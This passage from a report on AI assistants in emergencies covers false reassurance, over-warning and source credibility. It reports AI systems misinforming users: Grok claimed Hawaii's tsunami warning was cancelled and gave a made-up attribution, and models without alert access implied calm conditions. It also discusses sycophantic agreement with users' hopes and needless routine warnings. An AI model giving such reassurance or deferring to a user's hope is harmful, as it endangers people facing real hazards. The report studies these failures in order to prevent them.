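If assistants have the same effect, false reassurance is harder for users to discover than a false alarm, because it removes their reason to check. A person wrongly told that a flood is coming has a reason to look at the river or the news, and may soon find out that it isn't.

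The smoky street example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the resident asks an assistant about the alert and it replies that there are no active alerts. She assumes it has checked, and that this reply is 19 times as likely on a safe evening as on a dangerous one. The table also shows a neighbour who is more inclined to assume things are normal and gives the county's alert an eighth of the weight it deserves.

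| Estimated chance of a fire | After smelling smoke | After the alert | After "no active alerts" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident who gives the alert its full weight | 8% | 88% | 28% |
| Neighbour who discounts the alert | 8% | 47% | 5% |

The neighbour was undecided before asking and is now almost sure that nothing is wrong. Both responded sensibly to the reply, given what they believed about it. But if the assistant never checked, its reply is not evidence, and their estimates should have stayed at 88% and 47%.

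It is harder to say how readily people accept such a reply. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* reports a randomized trial in which participants judged how urgently medical cases needed care, before and after using a digital tool. In 29 cases, a participant was right at first and then got wrong advice from a symptom-checking app. The participant kept the right answer in 21 of them (72%). In another 170 cases, the participant was wrong at first and the app was right, but the participant switched to the right answer in only 63 (37%). These figures combine advice that was too calm with advice that was too alarming, and the participants were in no danger. They still give some reason to doubt that a later correction would reliably undo a false reassurance.

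### "It's probably nothing, right?"

People who hope that nothing is wrong may ask a question that suggests the answer they want. AI researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user *sycophancy*. In an emergency, a sycophantic reply only repeats the user's hope, but it looks like confirmation from a second source.

The closest recent test comes from medicine. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's consumer health assistant 60 written cases, each in 16 versions, and asked whether the patient should stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24–48 hours, or go to an emergency department. In some versions, family or friends played down the symptoms.

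Other people's reassurance had a modest effect on the assistant in borderline cases, where doctors would accept either of two levels of urgency. These remarks raised the share of changed recommendations in such cases from 3.3% to 13.3%. About half of all the changes were towards less urgent care, and nearly all the recommendations made after such remarks stayed within the range doctors would accept. In clear cases the remarks made no significant difference. Many questions about hazards are similarly borderline, such as whether to leave before an official order.

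A more worrying result, unrelated to leading remarks, was that ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%). Some of its explanations resembled normalcy bias. In a severe asthma case, it identified a rising carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing ventilation but discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

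That 52% comes from only two clinical situations, asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke. Other tests have also found lower error rates. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini correctly sent all five emergency cases to hospital. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of several tools, found that they underestimated urgency in between 2% and 17.2% of cases. Assistants seem to recognise obvious emergencies. The risk is greater when a situation is getting worse but still looks ordinary, as is the case with many floods and wildfires in their first hour.

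There appears to be no published test of leading questions about floods, fires or storms. The medical study is only a partial substitute, because its leading remarks came from family and friends rather than the person asking. A direct test would give an assistant the same facts in neutral, hopeful and fearful wording and check whether its advice changed.

A good reply can separate what the user hopes from what the user knows. Take the message "It's probably nothing, right? We get these alerts every spring." The first sentence is only a hope, but the second is some evidence about past alerts in that place. An assistant with live data might answer: "I can't tell you it's nothing. The Weather Service issued a flash flood warning for your area at 6.10 pm, and it runs until 9.00. If you're near the creek, move to higher ground now." If the assistant has checked and the user is right, it should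 say so just as plainly.

### Hawaii, 29 July 2025

*US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*, an SFGATE report reprinted in The Star, describes false reassurance from an AI chatbot after a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast. Grok, which is built into the social media site X, repeatedly told users that Hawaii's tsunami warning was over when it was still in force.

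| Hawaii time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.43 pm | Authorities issue a tsunami warning for Hawaii |
| 3.23 pm | Time at which, according to Grok, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center cancelled the warning |
| Later, in a post that The Star dates to the evening | Grok gives this false report to a user |
| Four minutes after the false report | Grok correctly tells another user that warnings are active and "evacuations are ongoing" |
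| Later in the evening | Waves reach the islands |
| After 10.30 pm | The warning centre downgrades the warning to an advisory |

The real warning lasted almost eight hours, but Grok falsely reported that it had ended after 40 minutes. The report named the right agency, gave an exact time and explained that data had shown "no significant waves". It ended with "Hawaii is safe." Details like these normally help people recognise a trustworthy report, but here they made a false one look like official proof to anyone hoping that the danger was over.

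Grok gave the wrong answer and a right one four minutes apart, so it evidently could produce the correct information. But the replies went to different people, and whoever got the wrong one had no reason to look for another. If the mistake had been broadcast, everyone would have heard it, and officials could have corrected it for everyone at once.

Users also complained about Google's AI summaries. One critic added "+ai" to a search to make a summary appear, then posted it and called it "dangerously wrong". Google replied that Search updates quickly and was by then showing a dedicated alert feature.

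The tsunami did no major damage, and the Hawaiʻi Emergency Management Agency's *All Clear* (2025) announced on 30 July that the remaining advisory was over. Nobody seems to have established whether any resident stayed near the water because of Grok. Grok's answer was still unjustified, because nobody knew at the time how severe the tsunami would be. Some users may even have drawn the wrong lesson from the mild outcome, since "Hawaii is safe" turned out to be roughly true.

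### Replaying real weather alerts

Cases like Hawaii's show that false reassurance happens but not how often. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) tried to measure its frequency. An incident in Tucson, Arizona, prompted the study. During a flash flood warning, a version of a weather assistant without access to alerts said there were none, although the National Weather Service had issued two.

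For four days in October 2026, Fadurudeen's software recorded official alerts and current weather for 61 US cities and six cities abroad. It had to record the alerts live because the Weather Service's feed mainly provides alerts that are still active. Fadurudeen built 117 cases from these records: 69 with an active alert, 32 in the United States with no alert, and 16 in places the Weather Service doesn't cover. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then answered every case under five conditions.

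- *Full system*: the model received the headlines of any active alerts, along with the instructions of Stormwise, the assistant that Fadurudeen had built.
- *Alerts only*: the model received the same headlines with neutral instructions.
- *Blind*: the model received neutral instructions and the current weather, but no alerts.
- *Blind with disclosure*: as in the blind condition, but the instructions also told the model to say that it couldn't see live alerts and to point users to official sources.
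- *Plain*: the model received only the question "What should I do to prepare in", followed by the place.

Fadurudeen read the answers to the alert cases and counted those that denied the alert or the danger. For quiet days, software counted how often the model rated the danger above "none" and how often "moderate" or higher.

| Condition | False reassurance during an alert | Any alarm on a quiet day | Moderate or higher alarm on a quiet day |
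|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Alerts only | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 (88%) | 1 of 32 (3%) |
| Blind | 26 of 69 (38%) | 31 of 32 (97%) | 15 of 32 (47%) |
| Blind with disclosure | 31 of 69 (45%) | 32 of 32 (100%) | 15 of 32 (47%) |
| Plain | No guidance given | No rating given | No rating given |

The model never denied the danger when it had access to alerts, but did so in more than a third of cases when it didn't. This false reassurance was always implicit. The answers described calm conditions or said there was no immediate threat, but none stated outright that no alert existed, as the Tucson answer had. Stormwise's template had included "no active alerts right now" as a sample phrase, which may have contributed to the Tucson error. Fadurudeen removed the phrase from the neutral conditions.

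Besides omitting the alerts, the blind model prepared the user for the wrong hazard in 19 of its 69 answers and played down the real one in seven. In 17 it addressed the right hazard anyway, perhaps because the current weather made it obvious.

### Why the disclosure instruction failed

Telling the blind model to acknowledge what it couldn't see did not reduce false reassurance. The rate rose slightly, though the difference could easily be chance. Fadurudeen contrasts this with *Failure-Transparent Agents*, a test of models whose tools fail, in which an instruction to be transparent cut false claims of success from 22.8% to 9.3%. One difference is that those models could see that a tool had failed, while nothing in the input to Fadurudeen's model showed that an alert was missing.

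Another possible reason is that the model mostly didn't follow the instruction, since only 12 of the 69 answers contained the disclosure. The experiment shows that asking for a disclosure is unreliable. It doesn't show what would happen if every answer included one, and it had no users, so it couldn't measure their reactions. An answer that says "I can't see live alerts, but conditions look calm" might still reassure someone who is hoping to hear that conditions are calm.

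### Quiet days, test alerts and missing answers

In the alerts-only condition, the model still raised some alarm in 28 of 32 quiet-day cases, although it called the danger "minor" in all but one of these. The blind model did worse, rating almost half the quiet days as moderately dangerous. Such answers are also harmful if users learn to ignore them, as the next section discusses.

The full system raised no alarms on quiet days. A likely reason seemed to be a sentence in its instructions telling the model to say plainly and briefly when there were no active alerts, without inventing urgency. Fadurudeen ran an ablation, a test that adds or removes one part of a system to see what the part does. Adding the sentence to the alerts-only condition cut alarms from 28 of 32 to 10, but removing it from the full system raised them only from none to one. The sentence clearly helps when the other instructions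 are sparse, but something else in the full instructions also prevents these alarms, and Fadurudeen hasn't identified it.

The plain model gave no false reassurance because it never gave an answer. In all 69 alert cases, it asked what the user was preparing for. During a flood warning, that question uses up a turn and relies on the user to name a hazard they may not know about, though it may be fair on an ordinary day.

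Two faults in the software could also have misled real users. The Weather Service sometimes broadcasts test warnings, and an earlier version of the study included ten of them as real tsunami alerts. Fadurudeen noticed only because one of the model's answers identified the alert as a test. Stormwise doesn't filter out tests either, so it could present one to a user as real. Stormwise also returned nothing in three of the 69 alert cases. Fadurudeen thinks these answers overran a length limit, because they needed nearly all the space allowed. If so, users in the most complicated situations were the most likely to get no answer.

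### How far to trust the numbers

Fadurudeen first tried to detect false reassurance with software that searched the answers for certain word patterns. It caught only four of the 57 false reassurances, and 17 of the 21 answers it flagged were not false reassurance. It also led to the wrong conclusion, because by its count the disclosure instruction cut false reassurance from 21.7% to 5.8%.

An earlier pilot with 16 cases was just as misleading, since it found no false reassurance in the disclosure condition. The small sample, which Fadurudeen blames, can't be the whole explanation. If the true rate were 45%, the chance of seeing none in 16 independent cases would be about 1 in 14,000, so the pilot's cases or its way of measuring must also have been different.

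The hand labels have their own weakness, because Fadurudeen assigned them all and also built the system. In a first pass over some of the answers, Fadurudeen marked six of the full system's 66 as false reassurance. More detailed categories, written after that result was known, reduced the six to zero, because all six had named the real alert and either played it down or dealt with it correctly. The new categories also separate answers about the wrong hazard from false reassurance. Fadurudeen disclosed the change and published enough detail for readers to regroup the answers.

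| What counts as false reassurance | Full system | Alerts only | Blind | Blind with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denying the danger | 0% | 0% | 38% | 45% |
| Denying it or playing the alert down | 5% | 1% | 48% | 49% |
| Either of these, or addressing the wrong hazard | 11% | 4% | 75% | 68% |

The gap between the conditions with and without alerts is large under every definition, so the main finding doesn't depend on the choice of categories, although the claim that the full system never gives false reassurance does. A second rater might also have sorted some answers differently, and the study can't show how many.

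The results also cover a narrow range of dangers. The cases included coastal, flood and air quality alerts but almost no tornado, hurricane, heat or wildfire alerts, and none at the Weather Service's highest severity level. The recording computer was asleep for 77% of the four days, so it probably missed many short-lived warnings. Fadurudeen tested one model in one system and did not score the quality of its advice. The study is strong evidence that a model without access to alerts can sound reassuring while one is in effect, but the 38% figure shouldn't be read as a rate for assistants in general.

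### "No alert found" and "alerts not checked"

Fadurudeen recommends that an assistant say whether it checked and found no alert or did not check. The model's input can be identical in both cases because it contains no alert in either, so the software around the model has to include whether a check was made. For example, Stormwise marks places outside the United States as unsupported instead of giving the model an empty list of alerts.

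| What the software did | What the assistant can truthfully say |
|---|---|
| Checked and found an alert | "The Weather Service issued a flood warning for your area at 2.50 pm." |
| Checked and found none | "As of 3.20 pm, the Weather Service lists no active alerts for your address." |
| Did not check, or the check failed | "I haven't been able to check for alerts. Your county's emergency page will have them." |
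| Checked a service that doesn't cover the place | "The service I use doesn't cover your country, so I can't tell whether there is an alert." |

It would be safer for the software to add these statements than to rely on the model to include them, because the model followed the disclosure instruction in only 12 of 69 answers. Fadurudeen's *Failure-Transparent Agents* offers further support, reporting that false claims of success fell to 0.8% when the test required models to tie their claims to evidence in a set format.

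A user may be in danger even when an assistant finds no alert. The Weather Service's list may be empty while a county evacuation order is in force, and a creek can rise before anyone issues a warning. The assistant should therefore say which source it checked and when, and should not shorten the result to "you're safe". If the user reports smoke, rising water or an alert on their phone, the assistant should give that report more weight than an empty list.

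When the assistant hasn't checked, it should also avoid describing pleasant weather, which made many of the blind model's answers sound reassuring. The resident of the smoky street already has an evacuation alert on her phone. If the assistant can't look up the alert, the useful reply is that it has no information that contradicts the alert, and that she should follow it and leave.

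## False alarms and over-warning

An assistant could avoid nearly all false reassurance by telling everyone who asks that they may be in danger. Most of its alarms would then be false, and people might learn to ignore them. Researchers have long disagreed about whether false alarms have this effect. Much of their evidence comes from US tornado warnings, most of which are false alarms.

### What counts as a false alarm

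A false alarm is a warning or alarming answer that no hazard follows or justifies. People often also use the term for other disappointments. Suppose a neighbourhood receives a warning to expect a metre of floodwater tonight, and one resident lives on Mill Street.

| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| False alarm | The river never rises |
| Near miss | The river reaches the top of its banks and stops |
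| Correct warning, place spared | The neighbourhood floods, but Mill Street stays dry |
| Overstated severity | Mill Street gets ten centimetres of water |

The resident may call the first three warnings false alarms because her house stayed dry each time, but official statistics use a different standard. The National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force, even if one touches down just outside it. By that standard, 74% of its tornado warnings over about five years were false, according to *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015). A warning counts as correct if a tornado touches down anywhere in the area during that time, even though many residents there may have seen nothing.

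Many official tornado false alarms come on days when tornadoes do occur. Barnes, Brotzge and Erickson (2010), in *Tornado false alarms on days with no reported tornadoes*, found that only 31.6% of false alarms issued from 2000 to 2004 fell on days when the local forecast office confirmed no tornadoes in its area.

When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true and 35% described one issued without good cause. Another 7% described a siren test or malfunction, and 2% said false alarms don't exist.

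### The cry-wolf hypothesis

The cry-wolf hypothesis is that repeated false alarms make people less likely to act on the next warning. In the simplest version, people notice that warnings keep turning out to be false, and this makes them less willing to respond.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked for the effect in deaths and injuries from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They compared places with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that were false), allowing for factors such as tornado strength and the length of advance warning. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, they estimated 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries. This is evidence about real harm, but it is indirect because they did not observe whether people ignored the warnings. Places with many false alarms may also differ in ways their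 model missed.

LeClerc and Joslyn tested the hypothesis in an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). LeClerc describes it in detail in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014). Students played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. A computer aid advised students to salt when the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on their group. The table leaves out a comparison group that got no advice.

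| Aid advised salting at | Times it advised salting | False alarms | Freezing nights it missed, of 18 | Average trust, from 1 to 6 | Expected cost per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | $1,056 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | $1,019 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | $1,012 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | $1,020 |

Students trusted the forecasts least and made the most expensive decisions when the aid raised the most false alarms. But fewer false alarms meant more missed freezes, and at the 40% setting students again followed the advice less. Among students who saw only the advice, trust, compliance and decisions did not differ significantly between the 20% and 30% settings. Telling students the chance of freezing helped more, as the section on uncertainty discusses. More than half of the aid's warnings were false alarms at every setting, so the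 experiment can't show how people treat warnings that usually come true.

### What residents notice and what they do

Trainor and colleagues tested both links of the hypothesis. They telephoned 804 people after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, usually within a few weeks. Most of the areas had official false-alarm ratios above 50%, but 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"). In the full statistical model, the official ratio did not predict these ratings.

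The model implies that the odds of taking any protective action fell by about 18% for each 10-percentage-point increase in the official false alarm ratio. People's own ratings of how often false alarms happened did not predict whether they acted. This is strange for a cry-wolf effect, which is supposed to happen because people notice the false alarms.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 adults in the south-eastern United States and found that the official false alarm ratio for tornadoes in a person's county did not predict whether they said they had acted on a past alert. On average, respondents estimated that 39% of tornado alarms in their area were false. The 'true' average for their counties was about 87%, and people's estimates were unrelated to the official ratios. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted.

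When Lim and colleagues also asked how people would respond after a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess them. Another question found that 55% would look for more information before deciding what to do, so false alarms might lengthen milling even among people who still take warnings seriously. The biggest changes in feeling were more relief and gratitude and less fear, and anger did not increase.

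### Why the results differ

The margins of error in Lim and colleagues' results are consistent with a fall of at most about 6% in the odds of acting for each extra 10 points, a third of the fall Trainor and colleagues estimated. The two surveys' results therefore differ in the size of the effect, not only in whether it is statistically significant.

One possible reason is that Trainor and colleagues had only 17 areas to compare, so a few unusual ones could have shaped the result. Their false alarm ratios also included the year of the event, so a county where the tornado arrived would tend to have a lower ratio. Its residents may have sheltered because they could see or hear the storm. Only 11% of the sampled phone numbers led to an interview.

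The later study also has weaknesses. Respondents were recalling alerts from an unspecified time, and "action" could mean collecting supplies. About 30% of them lived in counties where every recent tornado warning had been false, which left few people from counties with low false alarm ratios for comparison. Taking action may also lead people to perceive more false alarms, because somebody who goes to the basement every time has more reason to notice when nothing happens.

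Feedback probably explains part of the gap between the experiment and the surveys. The students saw the actual temperature after every decision, whereas no one tells the public that a tornado warning was false. The students also risked play money and a small prize rather than their lives.

Evidence from other hazards is mostly reassuring. LeClerc cites research in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily for a hurricane said they would do so again. But Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, linked both kinds of error to lower trust in the Weather Service, and lower trust to weaker intentions to respond. In 2026, Fadurudeen described the evidence as mixed. A modest cry-wolf effect seems likely where false alarms are frequent and easy to notice. The studies don't support the stronger claim that a few false alarms will make people ignore the next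 warning.

Forecasters still have to choose a threshold for warning. Lim and colleagues advise them to warn when in doubt, though not for every possible tornado. By contrast, the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported in 2017 that forecasters had begun requiring stronger evidence before warning and accepting more missed tornadoes as a result.

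False alarms are costly even if people keep responding. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under county-wide tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion.

### Seven false alarms for three true ones

Even an assistant that is rarely wrong can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a household faces danger on three days a year and asks the assistant about it every day. If the assistant raises the alarm on all three dangerous days and on 2% of the other 362, it will raise about seven false alarms and three correct ones.

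false alarms = 0.02 × 362 ≈ 7

share of alarms that are false = 7 ÷ (7 + 3) = 70%

This assistant warns on every dangerous day and raises no alarm on 98% of quiet ones, yet its false-alarm ratio is close to that of US tornado warnings. If it raised the alarm on 10% of quiet days, it would give 36 false alarms, and 92% of its alarms would be false. In Fadurudeen's alerts-only condition, the model raised at least a minor alarm on 88% of quiet days.

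Few people ask every day. If the household asks on the three dangerous days and on 27 quiet ones, a 2% rate produces one false alarm about every two years. But people tend to ask when something seems wrong, and an assistant may be more likely to warn when a user mentions smoke. If the rate on those 27 quiet days were 20%, the household would get about five false alarms a year. The relevant false alarm rate is therefore the rate on quiet days when the user has noticed something, such as a neighbour's barbecue or a siren test.

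Reducing false alarms is worthwhile only if the assistant still warns people on the dangerous days. Going from seven false alarms a year to three or four would not justify missing one of the three real dangers.

### Disclaimers, referrals and severity labels

None of these studies involved an assistant, but the cry-wolf effect may be stronger with one because its user gets repeated advice from the same source and often finds out within hours whether it was right, much as the students did.

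An AI assistant should include a caution only when something about the situation calls for it. A routine disclaimer such as "conditions can change rapidly, so stay alert" doesn't claim that anything is wrong, so it isn't a false alarm. But if it appears in every answer, users can't use it to tell a dangerous day from a quiet one. They may reasonably learn to skip it, and might then also skip a specific warning in the same place, such as one that the creek is rising.

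An AI assistant can also over-warn by telling users to call the emergency services. Someone who asks about a faint smell of smoke and is told to call may ignore the advice next time, when flames are visible. If they do call, the dispatcher has to handle a false alarm. The assistant can instead name the signs that would justify a call, such as flames, thick smoke or a person who can't get out.

Accurate severity labels let an assistant report a minor hazard without overstating it. In Fadurudeen's test, the full system's label matched the Weather Service's in 87% of alert cases, compared with 53% when the model had the same alerts but neutral instructions. Where an official severity exists, the assistant should pass it on instead of choosing its own.

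An accurate warning can also look false while it is still in force. Black and Ashley (2011) cite research in which tornado warnings saved the most lives with 10–15 minutes' notice, and longer notice was associated with more deaths than no warning. One suggested explanation is that people decide the warning was false when no tornado soon appears. An assistant can reduce this risk by saying when the warning expires and that it still applies if the sky looks calm. If no tornado arrives, the assistant can explain why afterwards, for example that the storm weakened ten miles to the west.

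### Could distrust spread to official warnings?

Someone who has had seven needless alarms from an assistant might also take the next official alert less seriously, though no study seems to have tested this.

The indirect evidence is mixed on whether one source's mistakes damage another's reputation. Ripberger and colleagues describe a loss of trust over the Weather Service's own errors, so their findings don't show that the damage spreads to other sources. However, people don't always distinguish between sources. Some of the people interviewed by Trainor and colleagues gave a faulty siren or a mistaken storm spotter as examples of false alarms, although neither is a forecasting error.

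Confusion seems most likely when an assistant mixes its own judgment with an official alert. If it turns a flood *watch* into "the Weather Service says your street will flood", the user will blame the Weather Service when the street stays dry. An assistant can avoid this by keeping them separate: "The Weather Service has issued a flood watch, which means flooding is possible. I'd move the car uphill tonight, but that's my suggestion, not theirs."

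### Did Hawaii's tsunami warning overstate the threat?

Grok wrongly reported that the warning of 29 July 2025 had been cancelled. Businger (2025), an atmospheric scientist at the University of Hawaiʻi, argued in a column for the news site Civil Beat that officials had alarmed many people needlessly with this warning and risked "crying wolf".

The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center forecast waves of 3–10 feet in exposed harbours facing north and north-west. Gauges recorded crests of 3 to 5.7 feet at four places, and no discernible waves reached the southern shores. Yet sirens sounded every hour all over Oahu, offices and schools closed early, and traffic came to a standstill. Businger criticises the state's civil defence officials for never narrowing their island-wide instructions to match the centre's forecasts, which he doesn't fault.

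The traffic was itself dangerous, because people leaving safe areas can delay those leaving dangerous ones. One Oahu resident told Straight Arrow News that evacuating took almost four hours (*Officials, experts grapple with how to improve tsunami warning issues in July*). The first waves were due about four and a half hours after the warning.

There were good reasons for a broad warning at the start. Businger himself explains that an earthquake's magnitude doesn't determine the size of the tsunami, so the first warning can't be specific. Forecasts become accurate to within 10–20% only after data arrive from ocean buoys and tide gauges. A spokesperson for NOAA, which runs the centre, told Straight Arrow News that the warning messages are notices of a *potential* tsunami, and Honolulu's mayor said there was "no room for hesitation or complacency". Neither was responding to Businger's point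 about the later hours, but a reader commenting on his column was, objecting that waves from the north can wrap around the islands and that a bay's shape can greatly increase their height.

A tsunami came and its height was within the forecast range, so the warning was not a false alarm, although it also covered the southern shores, which were spared. Businger argues persuasively that officials should have updated their instructions, but he doesn't say when the improved forecast was available or how reliable it was for those shores. We therefore can't tell from his column when people could safely have gone home.

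Even if he is right, an assistant shouldn't have declared the southern shores safe on its own authority. At 6 pm it could have told a user there that the forecast put the highest waves on the northern coasts, that the evacuation order still applied, and that they should stay out of the evacuation zone until officials lifted it. The next day, it could have told that user that the sea had risen 5.7 feet at Kahului, on Maui.

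## Source credibility: whom people believe in an emergency

A specific and correct warning can still fail because people don't believe the sender, or because they believe someone else who is wrong. After the Pacific tsunami alerts of 29 July 2025, AI-generated videos of giant waves spread within minutes, and many had millions of views before moderators or fact-checkers could respond (Beaty, 2025, *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*). An AI assistant has to compete with such sources, and it also affects how much people believe official ones.

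### Expertise, trustworthiness and responsibility

In the PADM, people judge a source by its expertise about the hazard, its trustworthiness and its responsibility for protecting them. Lindell and Perry base these three criteria on a theory of social power by the psychologists French and Raven. In principle, authorities could use rewards and punishments to make people protect themselves, but that would take constant surveillance, so they mostly have to rely on being believed.

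Expertise covers two kinds of knowledge: how a hazard works, and what it is doing now. A fire scientist on holiday knows how flames climb a slope but not where tonight's fire is. An assistant without live data is in the same position, but a user who sees that it knows a lot about wildfires may assume it also knows about the current fire. Trustworthiness has many definitions, but Lindell and Perry treat fairness, lack of bias, accuracy and willingness to tell the whole story as central. Responsibility comes with a role, so a sheriff has a duty to warn residents that a neighbour does not have.

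Most of the evidence for these three perceptions comes from research on earthquake preparation, where they correlate with the precautions people intend to take and do take. They may matter less, or differently, when people have only minutes to decide. Seeing someone else as responsible for protection can also discourage action. Early researchers blamed poor earthquake preparation on the belief that earthquakes were the federal government's job to handle. People who feel that an assistant is looking after them might likewise do less to protect themselves, though nobody seems to have tested this.

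Credibility is a perception, so a credible source isn't necessarily accurate. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, notes that announcements in the World Trade Center in 2001 told evacuees to return to their desks. Familiarity is different from both credibility and accuracy, since a close relative may know nothing about floods. Reliance means acting on what a source says, and people may rely on a source they don't find especially credible because they can't reach a better one.

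### Officials, news media and peers

People often trust officials but turn to others first. Most families in the Denver flood study, for example, looked to people they knew. Friends, relatives, neighbours and colleagues, whom researchers call peers, are easier to reach than officials. They also know whether someone has a car or a frail parent at home. The news media are easy to reach too, and in one study that Lindell and Perry cite, half the respondents checked the news at least hourly. Residents downstream of Mount St Helens often got information through channels other than the ones they preferred.

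Trust in officials seems to matter to how seriously people take a warning. In *The influence of disaster knowledge, official trust, and sources of warning information* (2026), Wei, Zhang and Bai studied typhoon-prone areas of China. They found that the warning information people received was linked only indirectly to how much risk they perceived, through their knowledge of disasters and their trust in officials. This is a statistical association, so it doesn't prove that raising trust would make people take warnings more seriously.

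A warning from a trusted agency can get a very large response. The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, issued a red warning for extreme heat in June 2026. Its *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* reports that 96% of people in the area knew about the warning, and 97% of those said in surveys afterwards that they had acted on it. Acting on a heat warning can be as easy as closing the curtains, so fewer people might follow an evacuation order from the same agency.

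A team at the University of Texas at Austin surveyed speakers of five languages other than English about emergencies, but had trouble recruiting them. The city told the team that some communities trust institutions less, according to Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?* (2025). For a user from such a community, citing an official may add little credibility to an assistant's answer, and confirmation from a local group or a relative may count for more.

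### The warning network

Lindell and Perry describe a *warning network* in which an original source, such as a weather service, broadcasts a message directly to households. Intermediaries such as radio stations also relay it, and households pass it on to one another. Some people therefore receive several warnings while others receive one or none. The versions often conflict, so people look for more information. The fastest channels, such as sirens, also tend to carry the least detail.

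An assistant that looks up alerts is an intermediary in this network. It hasn't measured the river or seen the fire, though it may seem like a source to the user. Even when the original message is right, the assistant can relay it badly in several ways. Suppose a sheriff tells Zone 4 at 3.30 pm to get ready to leave, and at 4.10 pm orders everyone there to leave by the south road. A resident asks an assistant about the alerts at 4.20.

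| Fault | The assistant's answer | Effect on the resident |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | "The sheriff recommends that Zone 4 consider leaving." | She takes an order for a suggestion |
| Delay | "Zone 4 should get ready to leave." | She packs when she should be driving |
| Missing source | "There's a wildfire near you. Leave by the south road." | She gets the right advice but can't tell who gave it |

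If the assistant doesn't say that the order came from the sheriff, the resident has to judge the advice by what she thinks of the assistant, though she might have believed the sheriff at once. She also can't tell whether the assistant, the radio and her sister are confirming the danger independently or all repeating the same order. The omission is easy to overlook because nothing in the answer is false.

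Errors also build up with each relay. If a message passes through three relays and each preserves it 95% of the time, it arrives intact about 86% of the time.

An assistant can also attribute a message to a real source that never sent it, as Grok did when it said the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had cancelled the Hawaii warning. Officials can also pass on a chatbot's mistake, as happened with the faulty hurricane graphic from Alabama that Bittle describes. The emergency manager who published it wanted local people to focus on the risk to their county. Residents received the graphic from an official, and only someone with meteorological training was likely to notice the mistake.

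### Warnings labelled as written by AI

Emergency agencies have good reason to want help writing alerts. According to Bittle, most emergency managers aren't very good at sending them and tend to use jargon and leave out information. Companies are selling them AI tools, and public communication is among the uses that attract the most interest. None of this shows whether people would believe the resulting alerts.

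People appear to trust a government warning more than one from an AI. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports this from two online experiments with 599 residents of China. Trust and the intention to take protective action were higher still when the government and the AI agreed. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 619 people in China for *Mismatch between warning information and protective behavior* and found that warnings from an AI and from experts each affected how people prepared. The effect of both together was smaller than the sum of the two. Bian and colleagues attribute this to information fatigue, but a second warning that repeats the first may just add little. The two results are compatible, since agreement can help without doubling the effect.

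British attitudes to AI forecasts are similar. In the Met Office's survey of more than 6,000 adults, about 80% said they would be confident making decisions with physics-based forecasts and about 40% with AI ones. However, respondents were mostly judging a technology they hadn't knowingly used, and an AI model that forecasts rain differs from a chatbot that answers questions about the forecast.

Studies disagree about whether labelling text as AI-written makes people trust it less. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment on public health messages with 1,500 people, found that saying at the start that AI had written a message made it less credible, and readers retained 17% less of the information. Readers who weren't told did not suspect AI, but finding out afterwards damaged the organisation that had sent the message. Cheng, in *Building trust in AI during crises*, reports that for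 emergency messages in the United States and Britain, clear disclosure increased trust, especially when the message said that a person had overseen it. Cheng gives no figures, so it is hard to compare this increase with the loss of credibility in the health experiment.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that labeling a news headline as AI-generated lowered its perceived accuracy by 2.66 percentage points, whether or not the headline was true. Labeling a headline as false lowered it by 9.33 points. People were skeptical of the AI-labeled headlines because they assumed AI had produced them entirely on its own. If the same is true of warnings, a label that mentions human review should reduce perceived accuracy less than one that mentions only AI.

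AI wording alone doesn't seem to make a message less credible. In February 2025, the Texas team ran preparedness advertisements on Facebook, some written by people and some by AI. Viewers often found the AI-written ads more credible and more worrying, while the human-written ones made them feel safer. Lucy Atkinson, one of the researchers, points out that people who feel safe may see no need to prepare. Texas Connect doesn't mention any label identifying the AI-written ads.

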